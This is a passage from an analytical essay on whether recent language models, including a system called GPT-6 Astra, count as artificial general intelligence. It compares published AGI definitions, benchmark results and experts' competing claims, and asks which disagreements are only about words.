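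Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as proof that similar outputs can come from different processes. Chen and colleagues could accept that, because they already describe machine intelligence as "alien". The experiment is more damaging to their case if we treat it as evidence about behaviour, because a system that stays confident when it should not is behaving worse than a person on a task that matters in most professions. However, the experiment dates from 2025, and the models it tested are now old.

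Other parts of the reply are also out of date. It describes models' mathematical successes as quick recombination of existing techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. That was a reasonable description of the minor open problems AI had solved by early 2026, but it doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859.

### Whether the inference excludes coverage

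Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues need to show that general ability explains the models' behaviour better than recombination does, but much of the evidence they used in February can't show this.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 that passing a law exam implies wider competence in a person but not in a model, because developers often tune a model's training to the exact types of question on the test. Chollet had made a similar argument about chess. The parity that Chen and colleagues ask for fails here because of this tuning, not because of bias.

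Invented figures show how much difference it makes. Suppose general ability and preparation alone are equally likely explanations at the start, and general ability gives a 60% chance of success at each of these tasks.

| Evidence | Chance of success from preparation alone | Probability of general ability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| A student passes an exam after a term's study | 3% | 95% |
| A model passes it after training on a vast number of similar questions | 50% | 55% |
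| A model works out an unfamiliar game | 10% | 86% |

The same exam result is strong evidence of general ability in a student but almost worthless as evidence of it in a model, because its value depends on how likely success would have been without general ability. Developers prepare models intensively for olympiads and PhD-level questions, so that likelihood is high, and outsiders can't measure it.

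The evidence since February is better suited to the argument. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the recent improvement at *Earthborne Rangers* make it very hard to believe that models only retrieve and adjust stored answers. The gains could still come from practice at exploring games and taking notes.

Some critics say that language models only interpolate between known examples and don't extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports contrasts writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, which lies between two styles in the training data, with writing "Eleanor Rigby" for the first time. Another contributor replies that the distinction is hard to apply, because language has so many dimensions that virtually every new input falls outside the range of the training examples, and because nobody can say what the distribution of most of the internet's text is. The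 criticism therefore can't be tested until someone specifies what would count as going beyond the data.

Chen and colleagues could also argue that coverage doesn't matter, and that a model is generally intelligent if it can do nearly every cognitive task that people do, however it got there. That would be consistent, but it would limit the claim to the tasks that someone has checked.

### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

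The public claims of September 2026 came with much less argument. At a briefing about Astra, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later say that AGI was created with this model, and he stressed how fast it could operate a computer. A few days later, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived.

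Both men have an interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term".

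Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is testable and probably true, given how often leading models still misread pictures. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, denied that Astra had achieved AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can determine whether Astra has achieved AGI.

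The evaluators cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. That may be true of some benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself, but the criticism applies poorly to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test and gave the model no advice on how to play. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, told Musser that in his own use Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

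Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, looks instead to financial markets. Economists would expect a coming explosion of growth to raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and firms with better prospects want to borrow more. Markets barely reacted to Huang's declaration, but this shows only what investors expect of the economy. A model could equal people at most cognitive tasks and still spread too slowly, or earn too little, to move interest rates.

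The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and found that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. Many of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. The society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests need a robot, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Anyone who declares that Astra is or isn't AGI is therefore relying on only some of the proposed tests, and the missing results don't count as failures.

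### What the definitions measure

Published definitions do exist, and they measure quite different things.

| Definition | What it measures | Latest published verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Whether autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | None by a stated test |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) | Performance against skilled adults, over a wide range of tasks | Chatbots of 2023 at the "Emerging" level |
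| DeepMind's cognitive framework (March 2026) | Ten abilities, against the spread of human scores | None yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025) | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-4 at 27%, GPT-5 at 57% |
| Marcus and Brundage | Success at eight or more of ten difficult tasks | No agreed result for Astra |

OpenAI's definition is the most demanding in practice. Taken literally, "most economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing, which no language model can do. Even if we count only work at a computer, the best result on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects was about one in six. So on the published evidence, OpenAI's Astra doesn't meet the company's own definition. Rebecca Johnson also objects that wages and institutions determine which work is economically valuable, so the threshold could move without the model changing.

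In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues rate a system "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. No system had reached "Competent" at the time. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still reports that verdict, but the verdict is three years old and concerns models that are no longer leading. On GDPval's office tasks, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat experienced professionals in about 71% of comparisons, which suggests the "Competent" level for that kind of work. Results in freelance design and animation suggest a lower level. A system's overall rating therefore depends on which tasks are counted in "most cognitive tasks".

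DeepMind's newer scheme addresses this by testing abilities instead of jobs. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists ten abilities, including perception, learning, memory, metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the model and a representative sample of people, then see where the model ranks among them. DeepMind had no scores to report when it announced the scheme, because it was only then launching a competition to build the tests.

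*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a list of abilities, each worth ten points. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
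| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores is more useful than the total, which depends on the choice to weight every ability equally. A model with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90% even if it forgot each day's work. GPT-5's zero on that ability should also be reassessed. Leading models now improve over ten plays of a board game by keeping notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the ability itself, not workarounds for its absence, so an evaluator would have to decide whether notes count. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but in August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to illustrate the method.

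Developers can also prepare for the tests under this definition, as they can under all the others except the economic one, because the list of abilities is public and includes example questions. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for new problems when they test reasoning, and they let evaluators substitute better tests as they appear. These measures help, but they can't ensure that a type of question is new to the developer.

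Gary Marcus, one of the many co-authors of that definition, cited a different standard in his response to Huang. He and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Models have clearly advanced on some of these. Others require a prize-worthy book or a Nobel-level discovery, which very few people could manage, so an ordinary human would fail the test. Chen and colleagues would call that unfair, but it is reasonable for Marcus's purpose, since he wants evidence that would be hard to produce by preparing for the test.

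### Two middle positions

Andrew Ng accepts that large language models are general but denies that they are improving in a general way. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from December 2025, he attributes their range to pretraining on the public web, which covers many subjects. He says progress became more laborious once developers had used nearly all of that text. To improve a model in one niche of finance, for example, they may have to find or generate data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many reinforcement learning environments. Ng notes that people generalise much further from far less data.

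Ng's description of how developers spend their time agrees with Epoch AI's reporting on the market for training data, but it is weaker as evidence about transfer. A company would buy legal data if the data improved its model by a few points, even if most of the model's legal skill came from elsewhere. Ng himself thinks models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this and piecemeal work to keep progress rapid.

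Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether models are intelligent. They separate three assumptions that evaluators tend to make together: that a system should do many things, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property which explains success. They keep only the first. A model's generality is then its expected performance over an environment of tasks:

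generality = sum over tasks of (how often the task comes up × the model's score on it)

This approach needs no theory of the mind, and it describes what a buyer wants to know. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still applies, because someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. A model that scores 90% on office work and 30% on visual work scores 78% overall if office work makes up four fifths of the environment and visual work the rest, but 42% if office work makes up only one fifth.

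Dhar and colleagues add a measure of reliability, because two models with the same average can fail in different places. One may fail only at the hardest tasks, while the other also fails at trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty, calculate how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale, and take 1 divided by that spread as a direct measure of generality. The idea is sensible, but the formula can give a more capable model a lower score. By their definition, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond gets 0.43, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 8 gets 0.15. A better measure would be how sharply success falls off at the model's limit, which is the same for both.

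Their proposal also does not settle the dispute between transfer and coverage, because a model that had practised every task in the environment would earn the same score as one that had practised none.

### Which disagreements are about words

Agüera y Arcas says that AGI arrived years ago, and Walsh doubts that it has arrived now, but they may disagree only about what the term means. Without it, Agüera y Arcas is saying that a language model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and Walsh is saying that it can't match all human cognitive abilities. Both statements can be true. *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that there may be a similar problem within the Nature article, which shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

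Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Much of his disagreement with Chen and colleagues, who published within weeks of that remark, may also come from their using different standards. His remark predates Astra and may not reflect his view of today's models.

Other disagreements would survive a ban on the word, because they imply different predictions.

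| Position | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: models equal people in breadth and depth | Ordinary thinking tasks, outside what developers prepared for, at which leading models do far worse than most adults |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: models don't generalise reliably to new situations | Steady success at new kinds of task, and in months of work without supervision |
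| Ng: developers improve models piece by piece | Training in a few fields that improves many others nearly as much as direct training would |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: models do tasks nobody trained them for | Evidence that training had in fact covered those tasks |

Vannacci's position is missing because no behaviour could count against it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this kind of criticism prescriptive, since it requires a system to be built in a certain way as well as to pass the test. They contrast it with empirical criticism, which a good enough test result can answer. Their own claim may have the opposite fault. If a system counts as general merely because it can attempt whatever a user describes, then failing at most of those attempts would not make it narrow.

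Establishing the first two findings in the table would require tasks that developers had no chance to prepare for, which outsiders can build. Establishing the third would require a leading developer to leave fields out of training. Developers have little commercial reason to weaken a model in a field such as law just to learn why it had performed well there.
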